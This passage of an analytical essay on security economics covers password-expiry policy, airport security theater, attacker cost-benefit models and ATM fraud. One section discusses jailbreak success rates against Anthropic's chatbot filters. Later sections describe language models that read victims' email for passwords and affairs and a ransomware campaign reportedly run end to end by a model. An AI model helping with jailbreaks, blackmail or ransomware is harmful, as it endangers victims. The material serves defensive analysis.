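| Periodic changes | "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)" | "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically" |
| Known compromise | "SHALL force a change if there is evidence of compromise of the authenticator" | "SHALL force a change if there is evidence that the authenticator has been compromised" |
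| Minimum length for a password used alone | 8 characters | 15 characters |

In NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), "should not" means "discouraged but not prohibited", while "shall not" permits no deviation. An employer could keep its 90-day rule under the 2017 "should not" and still claim to follow the guideline, but it can't under Revision 4's "shall not". The Wiert Corner quotes the stricter wording from the August 2024 draft. The revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments.

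Under the 2017 text, verifiers must instead check each new password against a blocklist, limit the rate of failed logins, and store passwords in a form that resists offline guessing. They should also let users paste passwords, which makes password managers easier to use. The server does most of this work, which spares users the daily effort that Herley complained about.

NIST now calls estimating the entropy of user-chosen passwords "challenging" and judges their strength mainly by length. It also notes that phishing and keystroke logging work as well on complex passwords as on simple ones. They work as well on long passwords too. A 15-character minimum also burdens users, but according to Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the revision, it applies only where a password is the sole protection.

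### How slowly practice followed

Forced password changes had plenty of support inside government. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, then a technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked the commission's social media staff why they were recommending frequent changes. They said it must be good advice because the commission made its own staff change passwords every 60 days. When the commission's chief information officer asked Cranor for research, the most relevant study she had was the one by Zhang and colleagues, which was about six years old.

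A US military rule on STIG Viewer (2017), dated a few months before NIST's change, justifies forced password changes in absolute terms: "Any password, no matter how complex, can eventually be cracked." It concludes that people must change their passwords at set intervals. This reasoning is close to the binary model. The premise is true if the attacker has unlimited guesses, but the passage leaves out how many guesses he gets and how much a change would slow him down.

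Seven years after NIST's advice, Trend Micro's *結局、パスワードの定期的な変更は必要なのか?* (2024) told Japanese readers that many firms were probably still sending a notice after 90 days and locking the account a week later, though this was a vendor's impression, not a survey finding. Users had also accepted the old advice. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues' *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* found that participants overwhelmingly thought periodic changes were important for security, though less important than some other precautions.

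Passwords now almost always meet composition rules. Under 1% of passwords in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts, fail minimum complexity checks, while 4% already appear in collections of stolen passwords. These figures come from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, as relayed in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* by a vendor's spokesman, who said companies were "winning the complexity battle but losing the exposure war". Descope, another vendor, reproduces Verizon's chart of exposed passwords, which has a sample of 7,345, and describes the complexity figure as a median. The sample therefore seems to consist of organizations or scans, and the 1% is probably the figure for a typical organization, not for all accounts pooled. Enzoic, which sells checks for exposed passwords, says it supplied Verizon's data on both complexity and compromise,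 so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

The 1% is a small achievement, since the software usually refuses passwords that break the rule. The 4% is more informative, because if both figures hold for a typical organization, at least three-quarters of its exposed passwords satisfy the complexity rule. An exposed password may have leaked from a stranger who picked the same one, but an attacker with the list will try it either way.

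### Stolen passwords

Brand and Makey originally argued that changing a password cuts off a thief nobody has noticed, and the arithmetic on guessing doesn't refute this. Someone who steals a password at a random point in a 90-day cycle has 45 days on average before it expires. That is enough time to empty a bank account, so expiry does little against a thief who acts at once. It can help against a spy who wants to read a company's email for a year. On the figures of Zhang and colleagues, a spy with ten guesses at the new password would get back into 18% of accounts. Expiry would shut him out of the other 82%, though he may well have found another way in by then.

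Verizon's figures offer some support for expiry too. According to SecurityInfoWatch, 73% of the ransomware victims in the report had had login details leaked in the previous year, and roughly half of the leaks came within 95 days of the attack. The other half were older, so a 90-day rule should have replaced those passwords before the attack. But the figures don't show that the attackers used the leaked passwords, and some of the replacements would have been the old password with a new digit. A company that searched leaks for its own passwords could have changed them sooner, whether the leak was recent or old.

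Password expiry also encourages people to write their passwords on sticky notes. Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful* estimates that an intruder could find a written password by searching 12 or 13 desks at a well-run site, and two or three at some others.

Both editions of NIST's guidance still require a change when there is evidence that someone else has the password. Brand and Makey's advice to replace a new system's default passwords, and any first password that an administrator has seen, also still holds. Schneier (2010), in *Changing Passwords*, applies much the same test to an encrypted file. Its owner can keep one password for as long as she keeps the file, unless she suspects that someone has learned it.

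The weakness of this policy is that it depends on someone looking for evidence that a password has been stolen. An organization that ends forced changes but never checks its passwords against leaks, or its logins for unusual activity, has less protection than before against a thief who stays unnoticed. In 1985, Brand and Makey recommended a simple partial remedy, which was for the system to show users at each login when and where their account was last used, along with any failed attempts since then.

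## When does a security measure reassure without protecting?

Many people trusted forced password changes more than the evidence warranted. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, coined the term security theater for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of guards who check visitors' photo ID in office buildings. A uniformed guard inspecting cards looks like security, but nobody has explained why a visitor with photo ID is less dangerous than one without.

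The idea depends on a distinction in *The Psychology of Security* (Schneier, 2007) between being secure and feeling secure, either of which a person can have without the other. How secure she is depends on the probability of various harms and how well her precautions work, and an insurer with enough data can calculate it. How secure she feels depends on her reactions to those harms and precautions.

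Schneier (2003), in *Beyond Fear*, offers a test of five questions for any security measure:

1. What assets are you trying to protect?
2. What are the risks to those assets?
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks?
4. What other risks does it cause?
5. What costs and trade-offs does it impose?

The answers lead to a final question, whether the reduction in risk is worth the new risks and the costs. Theater fails at the third question. A measure can also pass the third and fail the last. When a reporter asked Schneier how to prevent another September 11, he said it was easy: ground all the aircraft. That would work, but nobody would accept it for long. (He thought it perfectly reasonable in the first hours, when nobody knew how large the plot was.)

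### Why officials prefer visible measures

In January 2007, Boston police mistook blinking signs advertising a cartoon show for bombs and shut down parts of the city, at a cost of more than $1 million. Schneier (2007), in *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things*, argues that they overreacted because the signs looked like bombs in films. People would have lost their jobs if a box with lights and wires had exploded, whereas nobody would have asked why the police missed a bomb in an ordinary backpack.

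He explains airport rules in the same way. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, bans whatever the last attacker used, because a second attack by the same method would look inexcusable. An official who drops a useless rule gets little credit if no attack follows and may lose his career if one does. Keeping the rule wastes passengers' time, but that doesn't count against him.

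Effective security work may also earn little credit, because voters see checkpoints but not translators and informants. British police used ordinary investigation to stop the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and Schneier thinks they would have caught the plotters regardless of their weapon.

In the slides for his 2003 talk *Following the Money*, Schneier recommends making whoever can best reduce a risk accountable for it, which is roughly how American law treated banks in Anderson's comparison. This would solve only part of the problem at airports, because the TSA already expects blame for attacks but isn't held accountable for delays in the same way. Making it more accountable for attacks alone would produce more security theater.

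### How often checkpoints fail

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that testers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The numbers came from officials who had heard the results of a classified report.

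Two years later the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to the single unnamed source in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The inspector general's public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), confirms weaknesses in both screeners and equipment but gives no failure rate.

The TSA can't blame its 2015 test results on testers with special knowledge. The inspector general, John Roth, told the Senate in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015) that his latest tests used auditors with no special knowledge or training. They tested eight airports and got consistent results at all of them. In 2013 the TSA's head, John Pistole, had defended the agency by calling the testers "super terrorists" and saying they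 knew the checkpoint procedures exactly and could hide things no real terrorist could.

Roth said there was no easy substitute for checkpoints, and he did not conclude that they were theater. He said intelligence agencies usually don't know the attacker or have misjudged him. They had not known 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers. This is a good objection to Schneier's preference for intelligence and investigation, though Roth also listed plots that intelligence stopped and screening could not have detected.

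### What a saved life costs

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, tried to answer Schneier's final question in dollars. In a 2008 paper on aviation security, they divided the yearly cost of a measure by the number of lives it could be expected to save. Stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved. Armed air marshals cost about $180 million, far above the $1 million to $10 million that regulators normally accept. These results are uncertain because Mueller and Stewart relied on judgment to estimate how much risk each measure removes. But the marshals would have to be 18 times as effective as they assumed to bring the cost down to even $10 million per life saved.

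Their 2011 book, *Terror, Security, and Money*, avoids guessing how likely an attack is. It asks how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. If a program costs B a year and removes a fraction r of the risk, and each successful attack costs L, the break-even number of attacks a year is

N = B / (r × L).

The United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra spending reduced the risk by 45%, and that a successful attack like the one attempted with a car bomb in Times Square in 2010 would cost $100 million. On those assumptions, the spending breaks even only if there would be 1,667 such attacks a year without it, or more than four a day.

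The answer depends heavily on L. If each attack cost $200 billion, the spending would break even at one attack every 14 months. That is still far more often than attacks that costly have happened, but it is not absurd in the way that four a day is.

Screening can also cause deaths by making flying so tedious that some people drive instead. Mueller and Stewart, whom Schneier quotes, estimate 500 extra road deaths a year. At $6.5 million per life, that is a loss of about $3.2 billion a year. They took the 500 from the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, who estimated that the introduction of checked-baggage screening in late 2002 cut passenger numbers by about 6% and led to some 129 road deaths in one quarter. The 500 seems to be the quarterly figure multiplied by four. Mueller and Stewart applied it to ten years, during which travelers may well have got used to the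 queues.

Estimates of extra road deaths in the months just after the September 11 attacks mostly concern people who drove because they were afraid to fly, not because security delays put them off. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, attributed 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001 to people avoiding planes. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan put the number at 1,018 for the same months, but found most of the increase on local roads, where few trips would have replaced flights. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. A visible security measure may also reduce driving if it calms people, or increase it if it delays them.

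### The end of the shoe rule

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and passengers and crew stopped him. About five years later the TSA began making passengers take off their shoes. DHS ended the rule on July 8, 2025, saying that the change would shorten waits and that new technology and other layers of security made it safe.

The department's own inspector general soon found that TSA scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS then classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The TSA therefore could not work on the gap in its checkpoints. In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that it restore the shoes-off rule. A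 DHS spokesperson had denied that Kristi Noem, the secretary responsible, ignored the findings, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*.

This episode counts against the claim that shoe removal was theater. If the scanners cannot see into shoes, then X-raying shoes provided a check that the scanners don't. Noem's decision to drop the rule, one of her most popular, also counts against a strong version of Schneier's account of incentives, in which no official would ever dare to do so.

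Whether the rule was worth having is a separate question, and a closer call than its critics might expect. If each of the 1.8 million daily passengers Roth mentions spent 30 seconds on their shoes, the total would be 5.5 million hours a year, worth $79 million at the $14.50 an hour Herley used. At $6.5 million per life, the rule would need to save about 12 lives a year to justify that time, which is equivalent to preventing the loss of one full 200-seat airliner every 16 years.

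But the rule doesn't stop every shoe bomb. If screeners caught one in five, in line with the 2017 tests, detection alone would justify the rule only if, every three years or so, someone tried a shoe bomb that would otherwise have worked. Nothing like that has happened, so the case for the rule probably has to rest on deterring people from trying.

### Deterrence or theater?

A checkpoint that would miss an attacker's bomb can still deter him if he thinks it might find it, because a failed attempt would lose him a trained recruit and might expose everyone else in the plot. A rule against last year's method may also stop imitators who can't invent their own, as a reader commenting on Schneier's essay pointed out. Schneier would reply that there are millions of targets, and an attacker who gives up on planes can bomb a shopping mall. That is a fair point about protecting the country as a whole,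 but a weaker one about protecting planes, where a small bomb can kill everyone aboard.

People can claim that almost any security measure deters attacks, but the absence of attacks is very weak evidence that it does. Suppose there would be one attack every 20 years on average without a measure, and the measure halves that rate. The chance of a decade without attacks is then 61% without the measure and 78% with it.

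Better evidence would come from seeing whether the number of attempts changes when attackers' beliefs do. The 2015 leak revealed that screeners missed nearly everything, while the checkpoints did not visibly change. If attempts had jumped afterwards, that would suggest the checkpoints had been deterring people by reputation. Without a jump, either few people were trying or something else was stopping them. The end of the shoe rule is a similar test, but attempts are so rare that it might take decades to produce an answer.

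Attackers' choices are more informative. Plotters' messages and interrogations could show whether they dropped a plan because of a checkpoint, and what they did instead. The man who tried to blow up a plane on Christmas Day 2009 carried a sophisticated device with no metal in it, which suggests that its makers took metal detectors seriously. For common offenses, such as carrying a gun, an airport authority could also vary the visible measures at random and count how many people still bring guns. If a measure changes neither plans nor behavior, and also fails covert tests, it is fair to call it theater.

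### When reassurance is worth paying for

Schneier himself has defended some security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 American babies in 22 years, or one in 375,000. If preventing an abduction is worth $6.5 million, a bracelet that removed the whole risk would be worth at most $17 per baby. Schneier thought the bracelets were mainly meant to let mothers relax while doctors took their babies for tests, and that this was reason enough to use them.

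He says the same of the National Guard troops who stood in airports after September 11 with unloaded guns. They made little sense as protection, but people were more afraid of flying than they should have been, and the troops brought that fear closer to the actual risk. If fear was leading people to drive instead, which is more dangerous, the troops may have saved lives.

Reassurance without protection is justified only when people's fear exceeds the risk, and someone has to know that it does. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* records an objection from one of his audiences that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and will underestimate it. Reassurance also tends to outlast the panic that justified it. The phishing lessons that made some employees feel protected were not correcting an exaggerated fear.

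### The charge against AI testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues examined how companies and researchers applied it to systems that produce text and images. They found little agreement on what the exercise was for, who should do it, what to test, or what to do after finding a problem. They accepted that red-teaming could be useful and that companies might be doing it well in private, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk of AI comes close to security theater.

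Red-teaming showed the public that airport checkpoints were failing. It could show this because the testers had a definite task and someone counted how often they succeeded. A company that says only that experts red-teamed its model hasn't told the public what the testers were trying to do or how often they succeeded.

Some later tests are much more specific. In November 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published their joint pre-release evaluation of a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Mrinank Sharma published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study of filters that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The study gives enough detail to apply Schneier's five questions to the filters.

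The asset is the lives of people a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon might kill. The risk is that someone without the expertise to make such a weapon uses a universal jailbreak to get step-by-step help from the chatbot. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that defeats the chatbot's refusals on nearly any question.

Anthropic's filters reduce jailbreaks but don't prevent all of them. In automated tests, they cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version also refused far too many harmless questions. In a week-long public challenge against a later version, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

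The fourth question is harder to answer, because a would-be attacker may move to a chatbot without filters, and a developer who trusts the filters may release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. The filters' drawbacks are clearer. They increase computing by about 24% and lead to refusals of an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, or 3,800 in every million.

Whether that is worth it depends on how many people would otherwise have built a weapon with the chatbot's help, which the study doesn't measure. Mueller and Stewart's method would at least show how frequent attacks would have to be for the filters to justify their cost. If the filters cost $50 million a year and halved the risk of a $10 billion attack, they would break even if there would otherwise be one such attack every century.

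## Why are most possible attacks never carried out?

A criminal who wants money has to earn more from an attack than he spends on it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) use this to explain why most internet users can neglect most of their defenses and still go unharmed in a given year.

Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90% of people used the same password on more than one account, 41% shared passwords with someone else, and 14% had never changed their banking password. Professionals could be careless too. The Slapper worm was a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and over 60% of system administrators had not applied the fix for it, although the fix had been out for a long time. Yet Florêncio and Herley estimate that under 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. Five percent of two billion users is still 100 million people, but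 far more people had an obvious weakness.

### Robbing a crowd

Florêncio and Herley blame the habit of picturing one user against one attacker. They use a distinction that Hal Varian had analyzed for computer security. A weakest-link defense protects only as well as its weakest part, as a dike protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. A sum-of-efforts defense depends on the total effort of everyone involved. A user singled out by a determined attacker has a weakest-link defense, as in the binary model. An attacker who sends the same attack to a million people faces a sum-of-efforts defense, because he needs enough of them to fall for it to cover his costs.

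Let q_i be the chance that user i succumbs to the attack, G_i the attacker's gain if she does, and C the cost of reaching all N users. Let s be the chance that somebody else, usually a bank, stops the theft after the user has failed to. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − s) × (q_1G_1 + q_2G_2 + … + q_NG_N) − C.

An attack is less likely to succeed against a user who takes more care. If the attack makes a profit across all the users targeted, the attacker repeats it and others copy it. If it loses money overall, he gives up, even if some of those users would have been easy and lucrative victims.

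Suppose a mass attack costs $5,000 and reaches a million users. It succeeds against 0.1% of them, and each of those 1,000 victims yields $20, for a profit of $15,000. If users became more careful and the success rate fell below 0.025%, the attacker would lose money and stop. The 200 or so people who would still have fallen for the attack would then escape too, without having done anything to protect themselves. Economists call this free riding. Extra care by people who were already safe makes no difference, because the attacker would never have earned anything from them.

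Any one of the bank's checks can stop a theft, so the best check matters more than the average one. Varian calls this a best-shot defense. The attacker in the example would merely break even if banks stopped three-quarters of the thefts, or if three rivals robbed the same victims and all four split the money equally.

Someone can use her dog's name as a password for years without trouble. Anybody who learns the name can get in, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. So how common a bad habit is matters at least as much as how bad it is. People who reuse passwords should worry, because nearly everyone does it and criminals can now try leaked logins automatically on other sites.

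### Finding people worth attacking

A targeted attack, such as one that involves learning the name of someone's dog, needs separate effort for each person, unlike a scalable attack such as phishing. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that most kinds of attack are targeted, even though most of the attacks users see are scalable. For example, reading someone's screen from nearby is targeted because getting close to a million people takes much more effort than getting close to one.

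Suppose that a targeted attack in the invented example costs $50 per person, succeeds 10% of the time and gains $200 when it does. The attacker takes in an average of $20 per target, for a net loss of $30. To profit at that success rate, he needs victims worth more than $500 each. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that this rules out nearly everyone when value is very concentrated. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who needs above-average victims does best to ignore the other 98%.

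He also has to work out who the good victims are, and rich people aren't necessarily among them, since he may be unable to get their money out. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) calls a target viable if attacking it yields a net profit. Let d be the fraction of people who are viable, G the profit from a viable target and C the loss on a dud. Attacking everyone pays only if

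d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attacker who attacks everyone avoids a loss only if the profit from each viable target is at least 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker has to choose whom to attack, using clues such as a person's job or address.

Good clues are hard to find when viable targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, his clues must be about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, after decades of research and millions of cases. Clues that are right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is viable are right only about 0.9% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09% because he uses an approximation that breaks down at high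 probabilities.) The attacker can't easily improve his clues, because he would need to study many victims and has no good way to find them.

In one of Herley's examples, an attacker gains nine times as much from a viable target as he loses on a dud, and his clues let him rank a random viable person above a random dud 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, his most profitable plan catches 82% of the viable people, or about 8% of the population. If one in 100 is viable, by the same formulas he catches 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

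Herley thinks this is why scam emails tell such far-fetched stories about West African fortunes. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the person backs out. A story that most people find comical keeps them from replying. The few who do reply are the most gullible, and so the most likely to pay. Herley infers this from the arithmetic. Scammers may simply copy letters that have worked before, which would lead to the same kind of letter. Herley also suggests deliberately giving attackers more unprofitable targets, which a program could do by answering scam emails at length and never paying.

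Even a successful break-in may not produce any money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and forwards the money irreversibly. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before they start to bounce. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* concludes that the supply of mules limits this business much more than the supply of passwords does. Other uses of a hijacked computer paid badly when Herley was writing. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

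### Attackers who avoid work

A similar argument applies to flaws in software. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a particular flaw. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) start from the observation that an exploit costs a lot to develop and very little to keep using. An attacker who already has a working exploit has little reason to develop another until the first stops being profitable.

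In their model, a flaw affects a fraction θ of N machines, and owners patch them at a rate λ. The number still vulnerable at time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt).

In one study, owners could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. If it took them exactly six months, half the machines would still be vulnerable after 55 days. An exploit that initially worked on a million machines would still work on 100,000 after six months, which may be enough for an attacker.

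The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec and reported that all three held. Earlier studies had found attacks on only about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws.

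"The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model" concludes that once mass attackers have an exploit for one flaw in a program, they will largely ignore its other flaws, so defenders can focus on other software. That seems reasonable for a company that can't patch everything, but it holds only until enough owners have patched the first flaw, when attackers will want a second. The paper's data also come from Symantec, which can't record attacks it doesn't recognize, and rare exploits are the most likely to be missing.

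The prediction that attackers will be slow has become the least accurate. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the American government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited severe flaws an average of three days after disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

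But these times cover only the flaws that attackers did exploit. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws in that quarter, compared with 8,539 disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws in the quarter before. If disclosures continued at that rate, attackers started exploiting about one flaw for every 200 disclosed, so they still ignore nearly all flaws even though they now exploit the ones they choose quickly.

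### Does AI make targeted attacks pay?

The targeted attack in the invented example lost $30 a person because it cost $50. If the cost fell to $1 and nothing else changed, it would earn $19 a person. The attacker could then profit from targeting anyone worth more than $10, instead of needing victims worth $500, so people who were previously unprofitable to single out would become worth attacking.

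Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models will change which attacks are profitable. Until now, they say, attackers could put a lot of effort into one valuable target, but almost always had to put only a little into each target when attacking millions. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, makes the same threat to everyone because tailoring the threat used to take a person's time. A language model could read each victim's messages and look for whatever that victim would pay most to keep secret.

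They tested part of this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and slightly under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were real. In another test, a model working without human help found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee.

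The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the extra expense was justified if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The models cost 40 to 67 cents per employee, so $1 is a realistic price for reading one victim's mail. That price doesn't include breaking into the victim's computer first or getting money out of the victim afterwards.

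The same reasoning applies to software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If a model could find simple flaws at very low cost, obscure programs would become worth attacking, and they are often the least protected. The model's mistakes would matter little to an attacker, who would lose about 10% of his income if it reported a nonexistent flaw in 10% of cases. A hospital could not tolerate that error rate in a drug dispenser.

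Carlini and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws. That judgment is now weak evidence of what models can do. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the single-quarter surge to researchers' use of AI systems that work through a task by themselves. Before 2026, disclosures had usually changed by no more than 10% from one quarter to the next.

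Cashing in is harder to automate. A model can draft a thousand blackmail letters more easily than it can recruit a thousand money mules. In the invented example, an attacker who pays $1 per target spends $10 for each success, so he still profits if turning a success into cash costs less than $190. The number of mules he can find may limit him more than their price does. Blackmail avoids the problem because the victim sends the money herself. I therefore expect AI to change blackmail sooner than theft from bank accounts.

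Scams that depend on conversation could change too. If a chatbot handled the correspondence for almost nothing, a scammer could answer doubters and would have less need for a ridiculous story to drive them away. On Herley's account, more believable scam emails would be a sign that following up replies had become cheaper.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. Even at $1 a person, the targeted attack in the example loses money if its success rate falls below 0.5%. Judging by the phishing trials, it would be hard to cut that rate from 10% to 0.5% by training users. But a bank that used AI to stop 95% of the thefts would eliminate the attacker's profit, even if users fell for the attack as often as before.

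Faster patching also cuts an exploit's earnings. In Allodi and colleagues' model, the total time that machines remain vulnerable to an exploit is inversely proportional to the patching rate. If AI helped owners test and install patches twice as fast, each exploit would earn roughly half as much, which would offset a halving of its development cost.

AI that finds software flaws helps defenders only once somebody fixes those flaws. A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so the surge in disclosures should eventually make software safer, but for now it has also created a lot of work. Beazley Security notes that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws, paused submissions and cited AI-assisted research as the reason.

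A large organization has a further advantage, which is that it can put several defenses in an attacker's way. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what happens if AI makes huge numbers of attacks that all differ from one another. At present, a million copies of the same worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. Suppose instead that each attempt is independent, that the target has n defenses, and that each defense fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attempts gets past all of them is

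L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

If an attack must get past ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. With five million attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Restoring the 0.1% chance would take 27 such defenses, or the original ten with each failing about 11% of the time. Lohn describes increases like these as small compared with the millionfold growth in attacks. But seventeen more defenses would seem like a lot to employees with a limited compliance budget, so improving the existing ones looks more practical.

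The formula also assumes that defenses fail independently, but real ones often don't. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may get past several at once. A home user with two defenses of this quality is much worse off than the organization, since there would be a 64% chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through.

Lohn also models attackers who learn, so that a defense they have beaten once stays beaten until the defender notices them and repairs it. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Then 100,000 attackers together have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one breach. If the defender notices 10% of attempts, the chance falls to about one in 100 million. By the same formula, if the defender notices only 2.5%, a breach is almost certain. Small changes in how well attackers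 hide or how well defenders detect them could therefore matter more than very large changes in the number of attacks. AI could help either side, and Lohn does not claim to know which it will help more.

### What attackers did in 2026

Attackers seem to have been slow to adopt AI. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* announced the company's third-quarter findings in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked involved operational use of AI. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carry them out. Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of intelligence, said that AI-driven discovery of flaws really has exploded, but that company boards often confuse it with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized."

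The 8% is a share of reports, so it could be well above or below the share of attacks. It probably misses much ordinary use of AI, because investigators can rarely tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email. Rapid7 also sells security services, but that might be expected to lead it to exaggerate AI attacks. Beazley Security found a similar pattern in the second quarter of 2026, when disclosures rose by 36% but confirmed exploitation rose by only 10%.

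There are also signs of change. Beazley Security mentions JADEPUFFER, a campaign that the security company Sysdig judged to be the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. In December, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had warned that security teams would have to reorganize to handle the workload.

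The work-averse model would predict slow adoption whether or not AI attacks would be profitable. Criminals who can still get in with stolen passwords have little reason to learn a new method. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI has left the cost of targeted attacks unchanged. If defenders made stolen passwords much less useful, attackers might switch quickly, because the tools already exist. A better test would be whether the changes that Carlini and colleagues predict appear, such as ransom demands tailored to each victim's secrets or more attacks on programs with few users.

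### Attackers who don't need a profit

All of this assumes that the attacker wants money. Florêncio and Herley say their model leaves out revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame, as well as attackers who want one particular person's data whatever it costs. Spies, saboteurs and ideologues don't have to break even. For example, attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. He suffered no direct financial loss, and the attack would not have been worth carrying out for profit.

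*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* acknowledges that if an attacker's gain is infinite or his cost is zero, the profit condition no longer restrains him and the binary model applies again. No real attacker quite fits that description, since even a spy agency has limited staff and must choose whom to watch. But an attacker who values a target for reasons other than money can go on long after a thief would have stopped.

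Cheaper attacks matter for these people too, and their attacks don't have to be profitable. Carlini and colleagues expected the models of early 2025 to add little to what states could already do against a well-defended target, because states have the resources anyway. But lower costs let attackers reach more targets. An ideologue with $1,000 to spend can attack 20 opponents at $50 each, or 1,000 at $1 each.

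## How do real breaches happen?

If attackers avoid unnecessary work, most successful attacks should be easy. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) examined fraud at cash machines and found roughly this pattern. The engineers who designed the banks' encryption had prepared for attackers as skilled as government codebreakers, but most of the fraud came from dishonest staff, programming mistakes and careless management.

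Hundreds of customers sued British banks in 1992 over withdrawals they said they never made, and their lawyers hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the published literature.

### Fraud at the cash machine

Many banks generated a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key and taking four digits from the result. Anyone with the key could work out every customer's PIN, so the designers concentrated on protecting the key, but thieves mostly didn't need it. A bank clerk issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank refused to believe her, and discovered the thief only because he confessed. Two men convicted at Winchester had stood in queues to watch people type their PINs, then copied the account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank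 cards. One small institution gave all its customers the same PIN by mistake.

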